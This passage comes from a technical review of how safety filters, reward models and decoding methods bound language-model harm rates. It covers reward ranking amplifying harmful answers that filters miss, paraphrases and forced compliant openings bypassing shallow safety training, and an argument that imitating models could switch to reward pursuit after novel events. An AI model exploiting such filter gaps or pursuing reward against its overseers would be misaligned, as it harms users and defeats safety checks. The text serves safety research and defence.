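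Safety hacking is a broader term than reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking at inference time as a fall in true reward while the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep rising. Safety hacking refers to a single bad answer, so it can happen even at n = 1, when the decoder has nothing to rank.

### Contamination and amplification

Safety hacking has two stages. In the first, *contamination*, the filter accepts some harmful answers. Let ε′ be the probability that a base answer is harmful and passes the filter, and let a be the probability that a base answer passes at all. The harmful share of accepted answers is then

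κ = ε′ / a

In the second stage, *amplification*, ranking by reward raises the harm rate above κ, but only if the reward model scores the harmful answers that passed the filter higher than the safe ones. Ranking lowers the rate if the safe answers score higher.

On the running prompt, a filter that misses a tenth of the harmful answers and accepts all the harmless ones has ε′ = 0.00001, so κ is about 1 in 100,000. If the filter also rejects half of the harmless answers, κ doubles to about 1 in 50,000, because the filter accepts just as many harmful answers but only half as many harmless ones.

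A miss rate of a tenth is realistic. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on human-labeled answers, with settings that sent about a fifth of all answers to a second judge. Llama Guard 3 still confidently passed 10.9% of the harmful answers, and WildGuard, another open filter, passed 12.4%.

### What n candidates can do

Wachi and colleagues bound the harm rate using the upper tails of the reward scores. For a score t, let S(t) be the probability that a base answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let H(t) be the same probability for a harmful answer. For any t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

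(1 − S(t))^n − (1 − S(t) − H(t))^n

This is the probability that no safe accepted answer scores above t while at least one harmful accepted answer does. In that case, a harmful answer must win. Also for any t, the probability of safety hacking is at most

1 − (1 − H(t))^n + (1 − H(t) − S(t))^n

This second bound holds because a safe answer must win if some safe accepted answer scores above t and no harmful one does.

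Suppose that 1% of base answers are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. Then S(t) = 0 and H(t) = 0.01 for a suitable t, and the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. The bound is lower if a few safe answers score as highly. With S(t) = 0.001, it is 57% at n = 100.

These results agree with the nε limit for best-of-n. The constrained decoder still returns one of n base samples, and it can't return a harmful answer that the filter has rejected, so

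π(B) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε′)^n ≤ nε′

The lower bound equals the first of these limits when every harmful answer the filter accepts outscores every safe one. The theorem is therefore consistent with that limit and describes how a decoder can reach it.

The filter also lowers the limit on harm considerably. If it misses a tenth of the harmful answers on the running prompt, best-of-100 has a harm rate of at most 0.1%, compared with about 1% without a filter. With the filter, best-of-10 is no more harmful than the unguided base model, whatever the reward. Reaching a 99% harm rate would take about 460,000 samples and a reward model that ranks the harmful answers the filter misses above all others.

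### Why small average errors do not prevent failure

The paper's main theorem is that safety hacking becomes almost certain as n grows if the harmful accepted answers have the heavier reward tail. Formally, this condition requires thresholds t, depending on n, for which the expected number of safe candidates above t, n · S(t), goes to zero while the expected number of harmful ones, n · H(t), grows without limit.

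"Heavier" is a comparison between the two groups, and neither needs a heavy tail in the sense of catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose that the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ_S on safe answers and a larger σ_H on harmful ones. The chance that an error exceeds c√(log n) is roughly n^(−c²/(2σ²)), so among n draws the expected number of such errors is roughly

n^(1 − c²/(2σ²))

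If c² lies between 2σ_S² and 2σ_H², this number shrinks to zero for safe answers and grows without limit for harmful ones. Any bounded difference in true reward between the groups eventually becomes too small to matter.

Ranking by reward can select a harmful answer even when the filter and reward model are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, a safe one with probability 1 − ε and a harmful one with probability ε. The filter gives the harmful answer a safety score of b, just enough to pass, when the correct score is 0. The reward model overrates that answer by ξ and makes no other errors. The root-mean-square errors are b√ε for the filter and ξ√ε for the reward model, so both approach zero as ε does. But the decoder returns the harmful answer whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

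With ε = 0.0001, b = 0.95 and ξ = 1, both errors are about 1%, but the harm rate reaches 99% at about n = 46,000. If ε shrinks while n stays fixed, the harm rate goes to zero along with the errors. Failure stays likely only if n grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, so the theorem describes the risk of increasing n without improving the models that judge the answers.

### A toy problem

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example in which 39% of base samples are safe answers that pass the filter, 1% are harmful answers that pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for the accepted safe answers and 0.2 for the accepted harmful ones. The reward model adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for harmful ones.

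The harm rate among returned answers was 2.3% at n = 1, close to the exact contamination of 2.5%. At n = 8,192 it was 99.96%, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. A direct calculation from the same distributions gives a harm rate of about 14% at n = 100, where the limit for any reward model is 63%, and a harm rate of 50% at around n = 550.

Choosing an accepted answer at random kept the rate of harmful answers near its starting level at every n. With noise of 0.2 for both groups, the rate fell to zero by n = 32 because the reward model reliably scored safe answers higher. With noise of 0.6 for harmful answers, the rate reached 70% at n = 8,192. The simulation confirms the mechanism, but the researchers chose the fivefold difference in noise, so the results don't show how real reward models behave.

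### The language-model experiment

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues used 714 prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests, and set aside another 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt. The filter, Llama Guard 3, accepted answers it rated at least 95% likely to be safe, and the Beaver project's reward model ranked the accepted answers. A separate classifier from HarmBench then labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The harm rates below exclude cases in which the filter rejected every candidate.

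As n rose from 1 to 256, the harm rate rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. When the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the answers, filter decisions and safety labels the same, the rate fell to 6.8%. They also repeated the Beaver test with another filter, ShieldGemma, set to accept about the same share of answers.

A harmful answer is selected when the filter accepts only harmful answers, or when it accepts both harmful and safe answers and a harmful one has the highest reward. The harm rate is the sum of the rates of these two cases, apart from rounding.

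| Filter and reward model | n | Harm rate | No safe answer available | Harmful answer outranks a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, either reward | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Drawing more candidates nearly eliminates the first kind of failure, because at least one safe answer usually passes the filter. It also makes it more common for both safe and harmful answers to pass, and the reward model's ranking then determines which one is returned. At n = 256 both reward models ranked the same candidates, so the gap between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from the ranking.

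Among answers the filter accepted, Beaver gave more of its very high scores to harmful answers, while Skywork gave more to safe ones. A likely reason is that the Beaver project trains separate models for helpfulness and harm. A reward for helpfulness alone may score an answer that complies with a dangerous request higher than one that refuses.

In the ShieldGemma results, Beaver's harm rate at n = 256 was 14.8%. When both harmful and harmless answers were available, it chose a harmful one 35% of the time, which implies that both were available on about 39% of prompts. The worst possible ranking would therefore have produced a harm rate of about 40%, and a perfect one about 1%, so Beaver did much better than the worst case but still far from well.

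Excluding refusals understates how much the harm rate rises for users. ShieldGemma rejected the only candidate 14% of the time at n = 1, but rejected all 256 candidates only 1% of the time at n = 256. If refusals count as safe, the harm rate rises from roughly 10% to 15%, instead of from 12.1% to 14.8%. Drawing more candidates to reduce refusals therefore also removes some of the protection they provided.

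### Limiting how strongly the reward selects

Wachi and colleagues propose *constrained pessimistic sampling*, which applies the inference-time pessimism of Huang and colleagues to the accepted answers. The decoder clips the reward scores to a range of width R, weights the accepted answers using the earlier formula with penalty β, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

The coverage coefficient relative to the accepted base answers is at most 1 + R/β. The earlier chi-squared bound, with κ in place of ε, gives

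π(B) ≤ κ + √( (R/β) · κ(1 − κ) )

This bound does not depend on n. But the density-ratio cap for pessimism carries over and gives a tighter one. No accepted answer is more than 1 + R/β times as likely to win as under a random choice, so

π(B) ≤ (1 + R/β) · κ

This cap is never looser than the first bound, except where both exceed 100%. It also holds for any number of candidates, as long as at least one passes the filter. On the running prompt with κ = 0.00001 and R/β = 4, the chi-squared bound allows a harm rate of 0.63%, while the cap allows 0.005%, half the base model's rate.

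In the toy problem, with scores clipped to the range from 0 to 4 and β = 1, the harm rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n, although the cap allows up to 12.5%. Weaker regularization gave less protection, and with β = 0.02 the rate reached 15% at n = 8,192.

The method can't remove contamination, since the filter has already accepted the harmful answers. Wachi and colleagues bound κ by the filter's average squared error divided by b²a, where b is the safety score required to pass. The bound holds because the filter's error is at least b on every harmful answer it accepts. With b = 0.95 and nearly all answers accepted, guaranteeing κ ≤ 0.00001 on the running prompt would require a root-mean-square error of at most 0.3%, which would be very hard to verify on a single prompt.

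With Beaver, pessimistic sampling kept the harm rate closer to that of random selection than plain ranking did. With Skywork, its harm rate at n = 256 was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers, so stronger selection removed more of the harmful ones. Pessimistic sampling limited this beneficial selection just as it limits harmful selection. The gap is only about 13 prompts, so its exact size is uncertain.

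The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how much the developer trusts the reward model on unsafe answers that the filter passed. A developer with no evidence about this gets a known limit from pessimistic sampling. One who has tested the reward model on such answers may do better with plain ranking, up to the largest n tested.

### From 256 candidates to the theorem

With Beaver, increasing the number of candidates 256-fold raised the harm rate by a factor of only 1.5. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes unlimited n on a prompt where harmful answers have the heavier tail. The experiment averages over many prompts, including some where the filter may accept no harmful answers. Contamination was the larger problem at these settings, because 9.1% of the returned answers were harmful even without ranking.

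The number of samples at which harmful answers catch up is very sensitive to the score distributions. For normally distributed scores, Yano and Ishibashi estimate that the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

The same reasoning applies to safe and harmful answers. Suppose the safe answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the harmful answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, their top score catches up at about n = 260, but if it is 1.2, this takes until about n = 270,000. The formula doesn't account for how common each kind of answer is, and rare harmful answers would need more samples to catch up.

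The favorable Skywork result may therefore not hold beyond n = 256, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating past the number of answers scored. Yano and Ishibashi tested six reward models, including this version of Skywork, on mathematics and coding problems and found that wrong answers often had more variable scores than correct ones. Harmful answers may differ from wrong ones, but the same reversal could occur.

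The safety labels are also uncertain because the HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, and ranking can favor answers it mislabels just as it can favor those the filter misses. Wachi and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate the answers on a scale that penalized both harm and unhelpfulness. With Beaver, these ratings fell as n rose, which supports the main finding, although they do not measure safety alone.

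### Related evidence and untested systems

No one appears to have published a replication or a reply by early December 2026. The nearest independent test is the study of simulated robot control mentioned earlier. Khattar and colleagues applied a similar rule to saved decisions, keeping only the actions that a noisy simulator predicted to be safe and choosing the one with the highest task score. The chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates, rising to 161 when there were 75 candidates.

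Part of that rise may come from counting more of the hard decisions. With 5 candidates, the rule found no apparently safe action at 268 decisions, which were left out of the count. With 75, it always found one. In complete runs, which weighed safety against task progress instead of filtering, the share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. A perfect simulator lowered it to 4.5%, so imperfect checking helped on average but missed most of the available benefit.

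Better filters would reduce contamination, but even the best open ones still make many errors. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its own filter has an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 83.3 on answers, and that its misses outnumber its false alarms. Using two filters helps less than their separate miss rates suggest. Lee and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of 30 harmful answers that the commercial filter Jev had confidently passed. It would have missed about 3 if the two filters' errors were independent. They also tried language models as judges on a separate set of 10 confident misses that people had labeled harmful, and even the strongest models caught at most one.

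A stricter threshold may be a better option for best-of-n. Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 reduced its confident misses from 11.2% of harmful answers to 1.9%, but also left 63% of all answers below the threshold. A decoder with 100 candidates could usually discard that share and still have a choice. However, Wachi and colleagues report their main results at a single threshold.

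The theorem and the nε′ limit both assume that the candidates are sampled from the base model. A search that repeatedly extends or revises candidates the filter scores well can be far more likely than the base model to generate unsafe text that the filter accepts. Wachi and colleagues expect that this could strengthen amplification, but it remains untested.

Training against a filter gives some indirect evidence about ranking by reward. Lee and colleagues trained language models to lower the probability of harm that Jev assigned to their answers. According to a second judge, harmful answers that Jev confidently rated safe became rarer in all 11 runs, although in most runs they made up a larger share of the remaining harm. In two other runs, where the reward was only pass or fail, these answers became more common. Optimizing against a filter therefore doesn't always increase the harm that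 gets past it, and the result may depend on whether the reward uses the filter's probability or only its pass-or-fail verdict.

Agents select outputs repeatedly, so their risk of harm accumulates across steps. If every step of a task resembled the running prompt, a filter that missed 11% of harmful outputs would limit constrained best-of-100 to a harm rate of about 0.11% per step. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful output could reach 5%. In the robot study, the number of runs with at least two missed unsafe actions also grew with the number of candidates, under all three kinds of simulator error.

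## Whether the base model is a safe reference

The comparisons so far assume that the base model's harm rate ε is known and that staying close to the model is safe. But harm rates change when a user rewords the prompt, and measuring them takes far more samples than most safety tests use. A model that imitates careful people may also do things they would never do.

### How much ε depends on the prompt

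In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

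Another model also wrote 25 ordinary, non-jailbreak paraphrases of each request, and the harm rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. On a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. A density-ratio cap of 10 limits the guided harm rate to about 1 in 100,000 for the original wording but allows it to reach 100% for the paraphrase. The smallest estimates are rough, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst paraphrases produce harmful answers after far fewer samples.

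A density-ratio cap of M also limits the average harm rate over a mix of prompts, but the resulting figure holds only for the mix the developer tested. A different mix needs a new measurement or a limit on how much the mix can change. If no prompt becomes more than W times as common as it was during testing, the average base rate rises at most W-fold, and the guided rate is at most M · W times the tested base rate. With M = 10, W = 50 and a tested rate of 1 in 10,000, this limit is 5%. W can be very large if an attacker sends one bad prompt repeatedly.

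The average also doesn't show how the harm is spread over prompts. If ε is 1 in 10,000 on every prompt, best-of-100 with the worst reward is harmful about 1% of the time. If the base model is instead always harmful on one prompt in 10,000 and never harmful on the rest, the average is the same, but selection can't raise it.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often artificial prompts trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. They warn against treating the estimates, which varied substantially with the prompt distribution, as rates in deployment.

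### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester draws m answers to one prompt and finds none harmful. A model with harm rate ε passes this test with probability (1 − ε)^m. Setting that to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper limit,

ε ≤ about 3/m

because log 20 is about 3. For best-of-100 to stay within a harm rate of 0.1% whatever the reward, ε must be at most 1 in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 clean samples.

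The running prompt would fail because about 30 of the 300,000 answers would be harmful. Even a base model at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true harm rate of about 1 in 2.8 million, 28 times lower than the limit.

The tester could instead check the guided system. Showing a harm rate of at most 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs, none of them harmful. Best-of-100 draws 100 base answers for each output, so the system must still generate 300,000 answers, but the tester has to judge only 3,000. The result covers only the reward model in use, while a test of the base model covers every reward.

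### Estimating rates too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs lead to a given rare output in small models that always pick the most likely token. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations, and both beat plain sampling.

To estimate ε for a fixed prompt, importance sampling draws answers from a less safe model q and corrects for the difference:

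ε = average over answers from q of [ 1_B(y) · π0(y)/q(y) ]

where 1_B(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose q is harmful 10% of the time and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under q as under the base model. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues made such models by adding a vector to the target model's internal activations. They estimated harm rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would. The method requires access to the weights.

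Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model before and after safety fine-tuning. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the token log-probabilities and continue past the original model until failures become common. From the token probabilities of the sampled failures, they calculate how fast the log of the failure rate is changing, then extrapolate in a straight line back to the fine-tuned model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labeled answers. One of the test failures was a line of code that compares passwords unsafely, which a program can recognize, but harmful advice takes many more forms.

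Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion by training the less safe model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment, chosen because its true probability is easy to compute. Checking an estimate of 1 in a billion to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion answers, so we are unlikely to be able to check such an estimate for real harm.

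These methods give estimates, not upper limits. If the less safe model almost never produces one form of the harm, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show the error. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post about a similar extrapolation, gives the example of an unsafe model that insults people only with the word "numbskull". Mixing this model into the tested model doesn't help measure how often the tested model says "buffoon". The commenter suggests limiting the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which amounts to capping the density ratio.

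### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate over prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the harm probability of each test prompt and look at the highest ones. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

log(1/Q(n)) ≈ A · n^(−b)

They fit the constants A and b to the ten riskiest test prompts and use the fit to predict Q(n) for a larger n. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm rate above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1 in 1,000. The negative logarithm of the harm rate then falls from 9.2 to 6.9, and the formula assumes it keeps falling by a quarter each time n grows tenfold. This predicts a harm rate of about 2% for the worst prompt in 100,000. A cap of 10 times the base model's rate would allow 20% on that prompt.

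When misuse was forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Across all the misuse settings, 72% were within that range, and 34% of forecasts were too low. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for harm. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would pass 50%.

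The test prompts and the later prompts always came from the same source. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method usually overestimates risk, but can underestimate it when the test set misses a rare kind of prompt on which the model often fails, such as a new jailbreak.

OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations avoids artificial prompts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, it correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time on GPT-5 models, which makes it useful for noticing that a new model has become worse.

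### Safety that rests on the first few tokens

Two base models with the same ε can respond differently to guidance. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the two was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

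Starting with a refusal prevented most harmful answers even without safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, as the researchers fixed more opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. This is likely because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening during training, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

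Because of this structure, guidance can greatly raise the harm rate with only a small KL divergence from the base model. Suppose that on the running prompt the base model opens with a compliant token once in 5,000 samples, that half of those answers turn out harmful, and that no others do, so ε = 0.0001. A policy that always opens with the compliant token and then follows the base model exactly has a harm rate of 50%. Its KL divergence is log 5,000, or 8.5 nats, all from the first token. Averaged over a 500-token answer, that is only 0.017 nats per token. The reward model can favor this policy without any information about the dangerous content, as long as it gives higher scores to answers that start helpfully.

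A cap on whole answers gives the same protection whether safety is shallow or deep, because that protection depends only on ε. A cap on each token works unusually well when safety is shallow. If no token can become more than twice as likely, the compliant opening occurs at most once in 2,500 samples, and harm can't exceed that rate however long the answer is. Turning guidance off for the opening tokens would keep harm at or below 1 in 5,000. Qi and colleagues used a related idea in training. They penalized changes to the first few tokens, which made safety last longer under further fine-tuning. In a decoder, turning guidance off for those tokens would stop the reward from correcting needless refusals, and it wouldn't protect against harm that develops after an innocent opening.

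*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) both attribute the problem to training updates that act mostly on early tokens. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could not keep refusing at later positions, a failure more pronounced than in the other models tested. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state still registers harmful content deep into an answer if the developer inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of a reply.

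*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as normal, though it relies on the 2024 work for this. Its training method makes the model write a short assessment and then a decision, and the trained model differs most from the model before this training near the decision token. Guidance could presumably still change the outcome by changing that one token. With *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the KL divergence stayed high throughout answers to unsafe prompts and low on ordinary ones. Alignment can therefore be more than shallow, but a developer should test for this before assuming that a KL budget will be spread over the whole answer.

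### Why KL limits do not chain

A guided policy can be close to the base model but far from the trusted policy that the base model imitates, such as the behavior of the careful people whose writing it learned from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell (2024) explain that this can happen because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences can combine into a large one.

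Suppose the trusted policy τ never gives a harmful answer to the running prompt, and the base model π0 matches it except for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Then KL(τ‖π0) is only 0.0001 nats, but a guided policy within 1 nat of the base model can give harmful answers 15.5% of the time. That guided policy's divergence from τ is infinite, because τ never gives those answers.

Reversing the direction of the second comparison doesn't help. If τ gives a harmful answer once in a trillion samples, KL(π0‖τ) is 0.0017 nats, but the same guided policy is about 3.9 nats from τ, almost four times the sum of the two steps.

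Density-ratio caps do chain. If π(y) ≤ M₁ · π0(y) and π0(y) ≤ M₂ · τ(y) for every answer, then

π(y) ≤ M₁ · M₂ · τ(y)

A KL limit followed by a cap also works. Since the log of π0/τ is never more than log M₂,

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log M₂

However, ordinary training doesn't provide the cap M₂. Training minimizes the average of −log π0(y) over text from the model's demonstrators, which equals KL(τ‖π0) plus a constant. This loss heavily penalizes giving too little probability to something people wrote, but giving a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an answer nobody would write adds only about 0.0001 nats to the loss. If τ never gives that answer, no finite M₂ exists.

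A developer who has measured ε on a given prompt doesn't need the trusted policy τ for that prompt, because the bound π(B) ≤ Mε doesn't depend on it. The trusted policy matters in untested situations, where the only reason to expect safe behavior is that the model learned from safe people.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator could behave badly in new situations. Their imitator considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrator, and a program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length. Any program has a variant that behaves identically until some event E first happens and then pursues reward. If the variant needs Δ extra bits, its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. No amount of data from before E can separate the two programs, because they make the same predictions until then.

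After E, the imitator therefore assigns probability at least 2^−Δ to pursuing reward. A policy that only pursues reward is at most Δ · log 2 nats from the imitator. With Δ = 20, chosen only for illustration, that is 13.9 nats for the rest of the agent's life. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to come, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

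A density-ratio cap of at least 2^Δ also permits the policy, but a small cap keeps the behavior rare. If the imitator gives the behavior a probability of 2^−20, about 1 in a million, a cap of 100 keeps its probability below 1 in 10,000, while a KL limit of 13.9 nats allows the behavior every time.

Real language models aren't ideal imitators of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model without safety training. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The trained copy's design guaranteed that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation stayed within a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

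With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. Continuing the pattern added little divergence, because by then Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher achieved this only part of the time. When the conversations were made longer without raising the budget, silence stayed about as common at 10 nats and became more common at 20, although the average divergence per token fell.

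GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy with the smaller budget, where the base model has a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A policy within 10 nats of Mixtral can always do something that Mixtral does in only one in e^10 (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was closer to Mixtral than to the people Mixtral imitates.

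This experiment is only modest evidence for such a broad claim. The behavior it tested, a teacher staying silent, is rude rather than dangerous. There were also only three usable runs at each budget, and the judge was a weak model by current standards. The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple behavior, but not the claim that pursuing reward is itself simple.

The experiment used training, but the argument concerns the resulting distribution, so a KL limit allows the silent policy whether a developer changes the weights or guides a frozen model. Token-by-token guidance could reach this policy if its value function accounted for the higher rewards that follow an early silence. The policy would be difficult to reach with best-of-n, because a KL divergence of 10 nats requires about 60,000 samples. If silent conversations have a base probability of 1 in 22,000, best-of-100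 returns one with probability at most 1 in 220.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic imitator* as a remedy. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that remains plausible, and gives each next action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person what to do.

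A suitable setting makes it very likely that the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses. When it is, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, which is the missing cap with M₂ = 1. Any density-ratio cap or KL limit relative to the pessimistic imitator then also holds relative to the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do gets zero probability.

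The drawback is that the system often stops to ask for help. If the plausible hypotheses' predictions differ enough to leave 2% of the probability unassigned at each token, a 200-token answer has a 98% chance of at least one request. In theory, requests become rarer with experience, but the exact method takes too much computation to run. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might omit a relevant hypothesis.

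### Relying on several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid relying on any single model. Their algorithm takes k models, of which at least s should be safe, without knowing which ones. It repeats these steps for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability of that answer under every model.
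3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.

If no round accepts an answer, the system abstains. The chance that a given round returns y is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities of y, because the average over all k models cancels. This can't exceed the average over any particular s models. Adding up R rounds gives

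harm rate ≤ R · (average harm rate of the s safest models)

Suppose two models have a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 on the running prompt and a third is harmful every time. Picking a model at random gives a harm rate of 33%. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 4 keeps the rate at or below 4 in 10,000. If a developer then used these outputs as the candidates for best-of-10, the earlier nε limit, with 4 in 10,000 in place of ε, would keep the harm rate within 0.4% for any reward.

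The chance of abstaining depends on how much the safe models agree. Their *overlap* is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that answer. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% requires R = 44, which raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' rate.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts. One of the three sources hid a credit card number in its images. The method never returned an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were also the same image model, so they agreed perfectly.

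The overlap between different language models can shrink exponentially with answer length, so the method is better suited to short outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reduces abstention by using a coin flip to decide whether to return a rejected answer when every round fails, but the argument above doesn't cover answers returned this way.

Several models can also share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks that work on many. The paraphrase that led Phi-4 to give harmful answers 19% of the time was also the worst one for Qwen2.5-7B, at 45%. If these were the two safest models available, their average harm rate would be 32%, and with R = 4 the limit would allow harm in every answer.
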